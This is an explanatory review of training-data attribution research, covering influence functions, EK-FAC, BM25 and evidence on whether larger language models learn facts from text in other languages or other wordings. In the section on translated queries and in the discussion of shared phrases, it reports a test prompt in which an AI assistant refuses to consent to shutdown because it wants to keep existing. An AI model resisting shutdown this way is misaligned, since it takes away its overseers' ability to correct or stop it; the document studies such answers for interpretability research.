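# How language models of different sizes use training text in other languages and other wordings to recall facts

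## What does it mean to trace a recalled fact to its training text?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones. Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, in which a training program passes a very large collection of text through the network and, at each position, adjusts the network so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. The numbers that training adjusts are called parameters, or weights, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Models of different sizes can be trained on the same amount of text. For example, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained three models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, all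 on two passes through the same 160 billion tokens of English web text.

Factual recall means completing a prompt with a true answer. Chang and colleagues used prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and counted "USA", or a recognised alias, as correct. Their three models answered 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% of such prompts correctly, whereas guessing would almost never succeed. The models produce these answers from their weights, and training keeps no record of which passages each fact came from, so researchers have to reconstruct the origin of a given answer.

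Tracing a recalled fact is harder when the training text is varied. If a model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", the fact may have appeared in its training text as that very sentence, in a Turkish encyclopedia entry, or in an essay on polonium that never uses the word "born". Estimates from the weights of trained models suggest that larger models draw more on text in other languages and other wordings. But tests that withhold a fact from one language tend to find little transfer from another. The findings disagree partly because "source" can refer to two different relations between a text and an answer.

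### Stating a fact and changing an answer

A query is a prompt together with its completion. An entailing document is a training text that states the fact in the query or logically implies it. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of implication in which a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu. Entailment depends only on the text and the fact, so a person can judge it without running the model.

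Hundreds of millions of passages are too many for people to judge, so Chang and colleagues had a second language model score each one in windows of three sentences. They then checked 100 passages that the model had marked as entailing a fact and 100 that it had not. The model was wrong on 13% of the first group and 11% of the second, mostly where a passage suggests a fact without strictly implying it.

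Influence is the estimated change in the probability of the completion if someone added a given text to the training data or removed it. It depends on the model. The same passage can have a large influence on one network and next to none on another, for instance because the second had already learned the fact from elsewhere. Training-data attribution is the general name for methods that score training texts by their part in a model's output. (Chang and colleagues use "attribution" more narrowly, for finding entailing documents, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.)

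The texts that entail a fact are often not the ones that most influence a model's answer. Chang and colleagues studied a prompt that asks for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. The text with the highest influence score says that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a good guess, but it does not mention his language. For a prompt that asks where Alemayehu Shumye died, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly gives Addis Ababa, but the top text is about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model was probably guessing from the name. In a third case, the model wrongly gives "English" as the language of *Présent*, and a high-ranking text is a website notice that repeats many times that an entry is available only in certain languages, including English.

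Such cases are not rare. For moderately frequent facts, whose two entities occur together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, close to 40% of the ten most influential texts entailed the fact, and about another 40% shared at least part of a name with it. Some of the rest is noise in the method. For example, the top text for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit was a podcast announcement about comics and video games. But the Amsterdam text is a plausible cause of the answer, and a search for entailing documents would not find it.

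Establishing what caused an answer requires some control over the training. Akyürek and colleagues used a method they call novel fact injection. They found facts that a pretrained model failed to produce, trained it further on sentences expressing those facts, and kept the cases it now answered correctly. The model must have learned these facts from the added sentences, unless it already partly knew them or inferred them from related facts. To exclude both possibilities, they also built a set of invented facts about invented entities.

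### The influence formula

The most direct way to measure a text's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. Doing this for every passage in the corpus that Chang and colleagues used would take 365 million training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians devised in the 1970s, estimate the effect of each removal using a single trained model.

The derivation is short. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set it out as follows. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on a text $z$, which is low when the model finds the text probable. Suppose that training has found the parameters $\theta^\star$ with the lowest average loss over all $N$ training texts. Now add one more copy of a text $z_m$ with a small weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters shift a little.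 At the old optimum and at the new one the slope of the total loss is zero, and differentiating that condition gives the rate of the shift:

$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

The matrix $H$, the Hessian, holds the curvature of the average loss. What remains is to ask how this shift affects the query $z_q$. The log-probability of the completion is simply the negative of its loss, so the two minus signs cancel:

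$$\mathcal{I}(z_m,z_q) = \nabla_\theta L(z_q,\theta^\star)^\top \; H^{-1} \; \nabla_\theta L(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

Multiplying this by $1/N$ gives the estimated change in the log-probability of the completion from adding one copy of $z_m$. To first order, removing a copy changes the log-probability by the same amount in the opposite direction. Papers that track the loss on the query instead of the log-probability put a minus sign in front of the formula.

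The factor on the left is the query gradient. It lists, for every parameter, how much the loss on "Warsaw" would change if that parameter moved slightly. The factor on the right is the same kind of list for the training text. If the adjustments that make the training text more probable also make "Warsaw" more probable after "Marie Curie was born in", the product of the lists is positive. No word need occur in both texts for this to happen, and that is why the method can in principle detect a source in another language. (Within each layer of the network the product splits into simpler parts.)

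The inverse curvature matrix weights each direction of change when the gradients are multiplied. It shrinks the contribution of directions in which the average loss curves steeply, where a change would spoil the model's predictions on much of its training data. Directions that the rest of the data hardly constrain count for more. For example, suppose a network has two parameters, the query gradient is (1, 1), text A's gradient is (2, 0) and text B's is (0, 1). Multiplying the gradients directly gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. If the curvature is 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, A's score falls to 0.2 and B's stays at 1, so B ranks higher.

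For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full curvature matrix would have about $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so every practical method approximates it. Grosse and colleagues treated each layer as independent of the others, which let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they covered only part of each network and searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. Chang and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers and searched the whole corpus, which required an 87-terabyte index. They also scaled every gradient to the same length, because long passages have large gradients and would otherwise dominate the rankings. The resulting score is good for ranking texts, but it no longer estimates how much the probability would change.

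### What the formula estimates in a large network

Large neural networks don't meet the derivation's two assumptions, that there is one best setting of the parameters and that training reached it. Many settings fit the data about equally well, and developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the Hessian may then have no usable inverse, which leaves the classical formula undefined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the classical formula performs poorly in practice.

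Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with actual retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but badly for neural networks. Three differences accounted for most of the gap. Retraining from a random start can end at a quite different solution, whereas the influence formula describes movement away from the current weights. Practical versions of the formula include a damping term that holds the weights near where they are. And a retrained network often changes simply because it trains for longer, regardless of which text is removed. The approximation errors, from treating the response as a straight line and from solving the equations inexactly, were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks.

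So the estimates were fairly accurate answers to another question. Bae and colleagues gave that question a definition, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the final weights $\theta^s$, converged or not, and looks for new weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;+\; \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

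Here $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the model's output on training text $i$ has moved from what it was. The middle term makes $z_m$ more probable when $\epsilon$ is positive. The last term penalises changes to the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To first order, the solution is the influence formula with $H$ replaced by $G + \lambda I$. $G$ is a version of the curvature matrix that never has negative curvature, and $\lambda I$ is the damping. The PBRF has since become a standard of comparison. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for example, extends it to groups of texts and checks its estimates against this response rather than against retraining.

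The score measures how a completion's probability would change if the finished model were adjusted to make one training text slightly more probable while disturbing everything else as little as possible. A high score for a Turkish sentence on an English query therefore means that fitting the Turkish sentence a little better in the finished model would also make the English answer more probable. It does not mean that the model first learned the fact from Turkish text. The model could have learned the fact from English text and formed a link between the two languages at some other point in training, and the Turkish sentence could still have the same score at the end.

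How much this matters depends on the use. Bae and colleagues argue that the local question is adequate for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and that retraining is an imperfect standard because it mixes the effect of the missing text with that of extra training. This seems right for comparing texts within one model, but it is less reassuring for tracing the history of a fact. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a network during training. They tested how well their estimates match the PBRF, but left open how well the PBRF reflects training itself. The texts that taught a model a common fact may also score low if the model learned it early, because by the end of training its loss on that fact is near zero and the gradients are small. Chang and colleagues suspect that this saturation helps explain why entailing texts were scarcer among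 the top results for the most frequent facts.

### Scoring a ranked list

Any attribution method, like any search engine, returns a ranked list of texts for each query. Two of the common measures ask where the entailing documents are in it. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) takes the rank of the first entailing document for each query, inverts it and averages over the set $Q$ of queries:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

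Chang and colleagues use recall@10 to mean the share of facts with at least one entailing document in the top ten. Suppose the first entailing document ranks 1st for one fact and 4th for another, and a third fact has none in the list. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is then (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.42, and recall@10 is two thirds.

Both figures are hard to interpret without the details of the test. Akyürek and colleagues also report a recall@10, but theirs appears to be the share of *all* entailing texts that the top ten contain. Each of their invented facts has dozens of entailing texts, so even a method that always put a correct text first scored only about 8%. The number of competing texts matters even more. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an earlier gradient method, on small pools with about 300 distracting texts per query, its MRR was 0.401. The MRR fell to 0.001 when TRAK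 searched all 19.6 million sentences of their Wikipedia collection.

They measured influence separately, with the tail-patch score. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved text, using the original training settings, and recorded the change in the probability of the completion. The score is the average change over the top ten texts and all queries. On the Wikipedia collection, sentences labelled as entailing the fact scored +0.52%, while the sentences ranked highest by their influence method, TrackStar, scored +0.90%. So even a perfect list of entailing texts would not have been the list that increased the probability most.

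The tail-patch score has the advantage of being an actual intervention. However, it tests a text's effect only at the end of training, when a text that was decisive early in pretraining may have no effect. It also somewhat favors gradient methods, because a product of gradients closely predicts the effect of one small training step.

### BM25 and a worked example

The standard of comparison for all these methods is much older and uses no language model. BM25 is a search formula that ranks texts by the query words they contain. It performs well enough at finding entailing documents that studies of attribution routinely include it. In the version that *Off the Beaten Path* (2016) takes from the open-source search library Lucene, the score of a text $d$ for a query $q$ is

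$$\sum_{t\in q}\;\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ of the query. $N$ is the number of texts in the collection, $n_t$ is the number that contain the word, and $f_t$ is how often the word occurs in $d$. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency (IDF), which gives rare words more weight. The fraction grows each time the word is repeated, but by less each time. At the usual setting of $k_1 = 1.2$ and in a text of average length, one occurrence gives a factor of 1, two give 1.375, and the factor never exceeds 2.2. The ratio of the text's length $|d|$ to the average, weighted by $b$, lowers the scores of long texts. Other versions of the formula differ in detail, so raw scores can't be compared across papers.

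For example, a collection might hold 1,000 texts of equal length, with no query word occurring more than once in any text. The query is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". Search programs usually drop very common words, here "was" and "in", which leaves four words. "Curie" and "Warsaw" each occur in 9 texts, "Marie" in 19 and "born" in 99. Because the texts are equally long and no query word repeats within a text, the fraction is always 1 for a match, so each matching word adds its IDF to the text's score: 4.657 for "Curie" and for "Warsaw", 3.938 for "Marie" and 2.309 for "born".

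| Text | States the fact? | Words matched | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Yes | Marie, Curie, born, Warsaw | 15.56 |
| Marie Curie was born to two teachers | No | Marie, Curie, born | 10.90 |
| Marie Curie Varşova'da doğdu (Turkish) | Yes | Marie, Curie | 8.60 |
| Pierre Curie died in Paris | No | Curie | 4.66 |
| 마리 퀴리는 바르샤바에서 태어났다 (Korean) | Yes | none | 0 |
| The discoverer of polonium came into the world in the Polish capital | Yes, indirectly | none | 0 |

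The Turkish sentence doesn't match on "born" or "Warsaw", but it keeps the person's name, and names contribute most of the score because they are rare words. How badly BM25 fails therefore depends on the language. Between languages that share a script, it depends largely on whether the names in the fact keep their spelling. Against an English query about Pierre Curie's death, the German "Pierre Curie starb in Paris" would fail to match only on the verb. Korean writes the same names in its own alphabet, so a Korean sentence would have no words in common with the query.

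The English paraphrase about polonium scores zero, as does the Korean sentence. A shared language doesn't help when the writer has replaced every name with a description. At most 136 of the 1,000 texts in the collection can contain any of the four words, so at least 864 score zero.

The order of the table is also a problem. The sentence about the two teachers does not say where Curie was born, yet it outranks every statement of the fact except the literal one. A sentence about her husband's death also ranks above the Korean statement and the paraphrase. If the Turkish sentence were the only entailing document in the collection, its reciprocal rank could be at most one half. The ranking also does not show which of the six texts would affect a model's answer. BM25 returns the same ranking whether the model has 154 million parameters or 8 billion, but each text's influence can differ between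 the two models.

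## Do larger models draw on text in other languages?

The main evidence that larger models draw more on text in other languages is a single experiment by Grosse and colleagues. They took English passages that strongly influenced an English answer, translated the question and answer into Korean and Turkish, and calculated whether the same passages influenced the translated answers. The passages had almost no influence on the translated answers in the smallest model, but had more in larger models. The experiment was a small part of a long study, and how strongly it supports the claim depends on its details.

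### The models and the scores

The four models had about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. All were transformers, the standard design for language models. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Grosse and colleagues analysed the models after pretraining, before the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

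Even if the layers are independent of one another, each layer's curvature matrix is too large to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its matrix would have 16 trillion entries. They used a method called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). It relies on the fact that, at any one position in the text, the gradient for each weight is the signal entering the weight multiplied by the error signal at the output it feeds. If these two signals vary independently, two tables with a total of 17 million entries are enough to approximate the whole matrix. One records how the 1,000 inputs vary together, and the other how the 4,000 error signals vary together. EK-FAC then uses the tables to find 4 million directions of change in the weights and measures the curvature along each one from sampled gradients, which corrects part of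 the error from assuming independence.

For the 52-billion-parameter model even this took too much memory, so the researchers split each table into two blocks and ignored the links between the blocks. When they tried such a split on the smallest model, the scores agreed slightly less well with those of the full method. They also compared the smallest model's scores with the PBRF on five queries, and EK-FAC did about as well as a far slower standard method. They did not run this comparison on the three larger models, so the accuracy of those models' scores is an assumption.

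The scores cover only the MLP weights. Grosse and colleagues held fixed the attention layers and the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input, because most of the parameters are in the MLP layers and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. They accept that they probably missed some influence. This could matter for other languages in particular. If a model links "hydrogen" to its Korean equivalent partly through embeddings or attention, the scores leave out that part of the link.

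Calculating a gradient for every passage in the pretraining corpus would have taken as much computation as pretraining, so the researchers searched a sample of at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. To make this feasible, they compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory, and calculated each training gradient once for all of the queries. They had also tried a shortcut that used a variant of BM25 to pick 10,000 candidates per query and scored only those, but it would discard many influential passages in other languages.

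### Two queries in three languages

Grosse and colleagues used two of their English queries for the translation experiment. In "shutdown", a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks if it consents to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it would like to keep existing and learning. In "water", the prompt is "Water is composed of" and the completion is "hydrogen and oxygen".

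For each model, the researchers found the ten English training sequences with the highest influence on each of the two queries. They then translated the queries by hand into Korean and Turkish and scored the same English sequences against the translations.

The English sequences had negligible influence on the translated queries in the 810-million-parameter model, but their influence on both queries grew gradually with model size. An English passage contains neither the Korean word for hydrogen nor the Turkish "hidrojen", so matching words can't explain why it would make a Korean or Turkish completion more probable. Some of what the larger models had learned about water must have been available in more than one language. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the ability to generalise between languages increases with model size.

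### How much the experiment can support

The difference between the models in the "shutdown" result may come from how they handle different wordings, which Grosse and colleagues also found to change with size, and not from anything specific to language. In the smallest model, the passages with the most influence on the English query had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and shared only short strings with the query, such as "continue" and "existing". Translation removes those strings, so such a passage would lose its influence even in a model that was fluent in Korean. In the largest model, the most influential passages included science fiction about a ship's computer that seems lonely, and a resemblance in meaning can survive translation.

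This objection applies less to the "water" query, because even the smallest model's top passages often stated the fact for simple factual queries. But that query is then the only evidence about factual recall, and it concerns one of the best-known facts in chemistry, which any sizeable collection of Korean or Turkish text would state many times. English text can have some influence on a large model's Korean answer even if the model could have learned the answer from Korean text alone.

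The top ten passages also differ from model to model, so the comparison changes both the passages and the model. Scoring one fixed set of English passages in all four models would have separated the two effects. A different sample of the corpus could also have produced quite different top tens. When Grosse and colleagues fitted curves to the highest scores for each query, the curves for both "shutdown" and "water" had an infinite standard deviation, which means that a few extreme values dominate.

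The result appears as rows of shaded cells without numbers, which show a trend but not its size. Raw scores aren't comparable between models, so a useful measure would be the score on the translated query divided by the score on the English one. For an English query about how economists measure inflation, the leading passage scored 0.122 in the smallest model and 0.055 in the largest. In six other English examples, the passage shown also scored lower in the largest model, so the growth on the translated queries was probably not part of a general rise in scores.

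The experiment also tested only one direction, from English text to Korean and Turkish answers. It does not show whether Korean text influences an English answer, which is what someone looking for the source of an English statement would need to know. The corpus was also not searched again for each translated query, so Korean passages may have influenced the Korean answer far more than the English passages did.

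The smallest model may have shown no effect because it stored facts about water separately for each language, or because it was so poor at Korean and Turkish that hardly any English text could have helped. Either would produce a row of pale cells, so the cause is unclear. The result would be stronger evidence of a link between languages if the small model could also complete the translated prompts correctly.

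Still, the trend appeared in two unrelated queries and was gradual across four model sizes, so one unusual model is unlikely to explain it. This is reasonable evidence that English text can influence large models' answers in other languages, and weaker evidence about how fast that influence grows with model size.

### Foreign-language sources for English answers

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) briefly discuss influence in the opposite direction in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They applied EK-FAC to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, that the AI company Cohere had trained on the same data. They mainly studied mathematical reasoning, but they also asked each model 40 factual questions. They scored the influence of 5 million passages and looked for the answer to each question in the 500 that scored highest.

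Some of the training passages that contained the answer were in other languages. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, one influential passage was a Portuguese news report about an American climber, which mentions that Everest is the highest. For the capital of Belgium, there were passages in French and Spanish. In total, there were eight foreign-language cases for the smaller model and four for the larger.

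Ruis and colleagues did not conclude from those counts that cross-lingual influence shrinks as models grow. They did not translate all of the passages, so they noticed a foreign-language answer only when it contained one of their keywords, and they believe they missed most cases. Also, only 16 of the 40 questions were the same for both models, and the larger model's questions were more obscure. Answers in any language turned up 30 times for the smaller model and 15 times for the larger. If these totals include the foreign-language cases, those cases make up about 27% of the answers for each model, so there is no trend with size.

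The Portuguese report shares the keywords "Everest", "Nepal" and "Tibet" with the smaller model's English answer, and these names may account for part of the report's high score. The report is a plausible example of a foreign-language source, but it has words in common with the query.

Ruis and colleagues tested EK-FAC by removing high-scoring documents from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model and then retraining it. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This gives the method some support, but the test covered reasoning and reading comprehension, not facts in other languages.

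A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 replication of the translated-query experiment. The comparison of model sizes by Chang and colleagues can't substitute for one, because they trained all their models on English text.

### Multilingual fine-tuning

Other evidence from 2023 concerns fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model further on examples of a particular task. Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, started from XLM-R base, a multilingual model, and fine-tuned it on three tasks with 2,000 examples in each of five languages. They scored the examples with TracIn, an attribution method that does without the curvature matrix. It multiplies the gradients of a training example $z_i$ and a test example at the end of each pass through the data, and adds up the results:

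$$\sum_{e=1}^{E}\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_e)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta_e)$$

Here $\theta_e$ is the weights after pass $e$. Because the sum uses weights from throughout training, it reflects some of the learning history that a score from the final weights leaves out. Choenni and colleagues also scaled the gradients to the same length. In earlier trials of a related method without this scaling, unusual languages such as Korean had ranked highest suspiciously often.

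| Task | Languages | Accuracy | Translations among influential examples from other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (XNLI) | English, French, German, Russian, Spanish | 78% | 58–62% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (PAWS-X) | English, French, German, Korean, Spanish | 83% | 31–46% |
| Is a product review positive? (MARC) | Chinese, English, French, German, Spanish | 90% | Not applicable |

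For 25 test examples in each language, they looked at the 100 training examples with the highest scores. In XNLI and PAWS-X, each language relied most on examples in that language, but other languages supplied a large share. When they doubled the PAWS-X data for one language, more than half of its top 100 still came from other languages, except for Korean. The last column of the table gives the share of the foreign-language examples that were translations of examples already in the top 100 in the test language. Most were translations in XNLI, so the other languages largely repeated the same content, but most were not in PAWS-X, where the other languages mainly added new content.

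A retraining test also supported the scores. When Choenni and colleagues removed the highest-scoring PAWS-X examples and retrained the model, it became less confident in its correct answers. Removing more than about 100 examples made little further difference.

Korean was the most isolated language, but it still supplied about 13% of the most influential PAWS-X examples on average. Only about 11% of those Korean examples were entirely in Korean script, and Choenni and colleagues suggest that the mixture of languages in the rest may explain their influence. When they left Korean out of the fine-tuning data, the new model reached 74% accuracy, but only 5% of its most influential examples were translations of the Korean examples that had ranked highest before. So the examples that are most influential when a language is in the training data are a poor guide to which would be most influential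 without it.

All of this is weaker evidence about facts learned in pretraining. The model only had to choose between two labels, and a German example in which two sentences list the same names in a different order can teach a rule that works equally well in Spanish. A model couldn't use such a rule to recall where Marie Curie was born. The model also had links between the languages from its multilingual pretraining, and Choenni and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to separate. They also suspect that languages may share less in tasks such as generating text, where the details of each language matter more. Because they fine-tuned a model of only one size, their results can't show whether sharing grows with scale.

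## Do larger models draw on text that shares few words with the question?

Lexical overlap is the number of words or tokens that a query and a training text share. Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential texts overlapped less with the query in their larger models, but the clearest cases were long answers from an AI assistant. For simple facts, the top passages often stated the fact at every model size, so overlap changed less. Other researchers have inserted new facts into training, in one wording or several, which gives evidence that doesn't depend on influence estimates. One such experiment, from September 2026, suggests that larger models gain more from text that explains a fact in different words.

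### Shared phrases and shared themes

In the 810-million-parameter model, all 20 of the most influential passages for the "shutdown" query shared short strings of tokens with it. One was a news report about an Israeli coalition that had "no right to continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few tokens with the query. The story about the ship's computer came first, followed by one about a man dying of thirst in a desert who faces a snake. The desert story is about someone trying to stay alive, though it has nothing to do with AI.

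In the "trade" query, a user proposes a bargain between two parts of an AI assistant. The part responsible for helpfulness would be allowed to give a slightly harmful answer now, and the part responsible for harmlessness would be allowed to give a slightly unhelpful one next time. The assistant refuses, partly because such trades encourage "a race to the bottom". The leading passage for the small model was a comment about parody and misinformation that happens to contain that phrase. For the large model, it was an article about choosing goals for AI agents that uses a cleaning robot as its example. Other queries showed a similar contrast between the two models.

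| Query | Passage shown for 810 million parameters | Score | Passage shown for 52 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | Comment on parody, with "race to the bottom" | 0.681 | Article on goals for AI agents | 0.126 |
| Joke answer about Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Post about a remix of a Nickelback song | 2.570 | Satire about Scottish villages after Brexit | 0.096 |
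| Sum about a girl selling clips | Lawsuit over clips in a lift accident | 0.411 | Worked average of numbers of friends | 0.081 |
| Search program with disguised variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | 0.149 | The same kind of search program in Java | 0.015 |
| How economists measure inflation | Textbook passage naming the Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | Exam notes naming the Consumer Price Index | 0.055 |

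When choosing which passages to print, Grosse and colleagues left out those whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. For the Java example, they printed the third of those that remained. They did not count shared words across the lists, so the evidence for the trend comes mostly from reading the passages.

The small model may also have been at a disadvantage because the assistant's answers came from a model larger than any of the four. An 810-million-parameter model might never produce a joke about Bieber selling Vancouver to the Russians. If it can't predict the content of an answer, a training passage may do little more than raise the probability it gives to a single word, such as "Nickelback".

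Paraphrastic influence comes from training text that gives the same content in different words of the same language. The desert story shares a theme with the assistant's answer, but not its content. It is evidence that large models generalise more abstractly, but it does not show whether they learn where Marie Curie was born from a sentence about the discoverer of polonium.

### Simple facts

The "inflation" query pairs the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". The top passage for the small model stated that this index is the most common measure of inflation. The top passage for the large model was a jumble of exam questions about national income, but it stated nearly the same thing. Grosse and colleagues report that, for simple factual queries, the top 100 passages often contained the information needed to answer, at every model size.

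Larger models' shift away from text that shares words with the query is clearest for queries that are not about facts, partly because a plain statement of a fact usually contains the words of both the question and the answer. The top-ranked passages could therefore be much the same for a model that has learned the fact and one that has only learned to associate strings.

One factual query does suggest a change with size. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", the most influential passages consistently contained a phrase close to the prompt, followed by the name. In the larger models, the phrasing of these passages varied considerably. But this observation comes from reading the lists of passages, not from measuring how much the wording varied at each size.

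Larger models still draw on exact wording when they have to reproduce it. When the completion came from a famous text, such as the Gettysburg Address or the first line of *Anna Karenina*, the top 100 passages for every model examined all contained text nearly identical to it.

### Rewording an invented fact

Grosse and colleagues tested wording directly by writing their own training sentences and calculating the influence each would have. They used invented facts so that the model would have to learn a new association. One query paired the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the completion "Zorald Pfaff", and the other paired "Gleem is composed of" with "hydrogenium and oxium".

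Various rewordings kept their influence as long as they preserved the meaning and put the answer after the subject. Influence fell when the new wording changed the meaning, and it was almost zero for sentences that left out the answer or were unrelated. The scores therefore depended on the relation between the subject and the answer, not only on whether the right words were present. Results were similar for real facts.

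This is good evidence for paraphrastic influence, but only of a limited kind. The sentences that kept their influence still had to contain the answer word for word, so the tests covered different ways of expressing "was the first president of" but not of referring to Zorald Pfaff. A sentence that replaces every name with a description is a much harder case. The tests also don't show whether reworded sentences keep more of their influence in larger models.

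### Word order

Reversing the sentence had a much larger effect than rewording it. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" states the same fact as the query but had far less influence. When Grosse and colleagues removed the part about the presidency, the score did not change. The remaining influence had therefore come from the name alone, and the model had learned nothing about who was president from the reversed sentence. The results for the Gleem sentences were the same.

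Translation pairs showed the effect too. One query was an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation as the completion. Most of the 100 most influential passages also put English before Mandarin. When the researchers swapped the two languages within these passages, the influence fell by at least a factor of ten, and the trend was consistent across model sizes. The one pair they print in full shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text on its own scored 0.020, so most of that pair's remaining influence probably had little to do with translation.

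Grosse and colleagues suggest this is because a transformer processes the words it has already read from the lower layers upwards, but works out the details of its next prediction in the upper layers. The model reads "Zorald Pfaff" in the reversed sentence but has to predict it in the query. Training on the reversed sentence mostly adjusts how the lower layers represent Pfaff and does not directly change the upper layers that would have to produce his name.

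So a text can entail a fact, share nearly all of its words with the query and still have little influence. An example would be "Warsaw is the birthplace of Marie Curie" for the query "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". However, Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to connect the two word orders through larger changes during training that the influence scores don't capture.

### Influence spread over many texts

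In every row of the table above, the passage shown for the larger model had the lower score. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. For "trade", one more copy of the small model's top passage would nearly double the probability of the assistant's answer, while one more copy of the large model's top passage would raise it by only 13%. For "inflation", the increases are 13% for the small model and 6% for the large one.

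Raw scores are hard to compare between models, so the fall alone does not prove that large models combine more sources. The size of the scores within the largest model is stronger evidence. Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest scores for eight queries in that model, and none exceeded 1. Scores above 0.1 were rare. Suppose that training has to raise the probability of the right answer from 1 in 1,000 to one half. The log-probability must then rise by about 6.2. If effects added up, this would take more than 100 passages as influential as the leading one for "inflation".

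The highest scores follow a power law. Above some minimum $x_{\min}$, the share of passages with a score greater than $x$ is

$$\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

(The paper prints the exponent as $-\alpha$, but its later description of the curve fits only the version here.) For the "water" query, $\alpha$ was 2.57, so passages with twice the score were about three times as rare. If the curve continues this way, searching ten times as many passages would raise the top score about fourfold. The passage at the top of a list therefore depends heavily on how much of the corpus the researchers searched.

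Influence can be concentrated in a small share of passages and still be spread across many of them. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. The search covered millions of passages, so that 1% still contains tens of thousands. These shares are rough because the researchers had to leave out negative scores, which they suspect makes influence look less concentrated than it is.

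It is therefore misleading to speak of *the* source of an answer. Even a passage that contains the exact answer may have little influence. The highest-scoring passage for the line from *Anna Karenina*, a review of another novel, quotes the line in full but scored only 0.009. Removing that review would lower the probability of the line by less than 1%, presumably because many other texts quote the same line.

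Factual answers seem to depend on particular texts more than some other answers do. Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with mathematical reasoning and found that, after adjusting for how much information each completion contained, the highest-ranked documents usually had more total influence on the factual questions. The influence per document also varied more for factual questions, especially in the 35-billion-parameter model. It therefore makes sense to look for a set of influential texts behind a fact, though for an obscure fact the set may be small.

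### New facts in one wording or several

A more direct test of whether a model can learn a fact from differently worded text is to control the training text and then ask about the fact in wording the model has not seen.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created 100,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of all of them, then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people. They tested the models on the same questions about the other half.

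With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in different wordings and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Much of the gain came from the shuffling. Five wordings in a fixed order gave 41%, while a single wording in five orders gave 70%. When the order never changed, the models tended to link each attribute to the sentences before it rather than to the person's name. The birth date, which always came directly after the name, was the only attribute they could often recall after reading a single version. Allen-Zhu and Li add in a footnote that translating biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%.

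A larger model, with 682 million parameters, still failed after 1,350 passes through the single biographies, and Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results at 1 billion parameters in later work. These models are considerably smaller than the ones in which Grosse and colleagues saw the clearest changes, and they were trained only on biographies.

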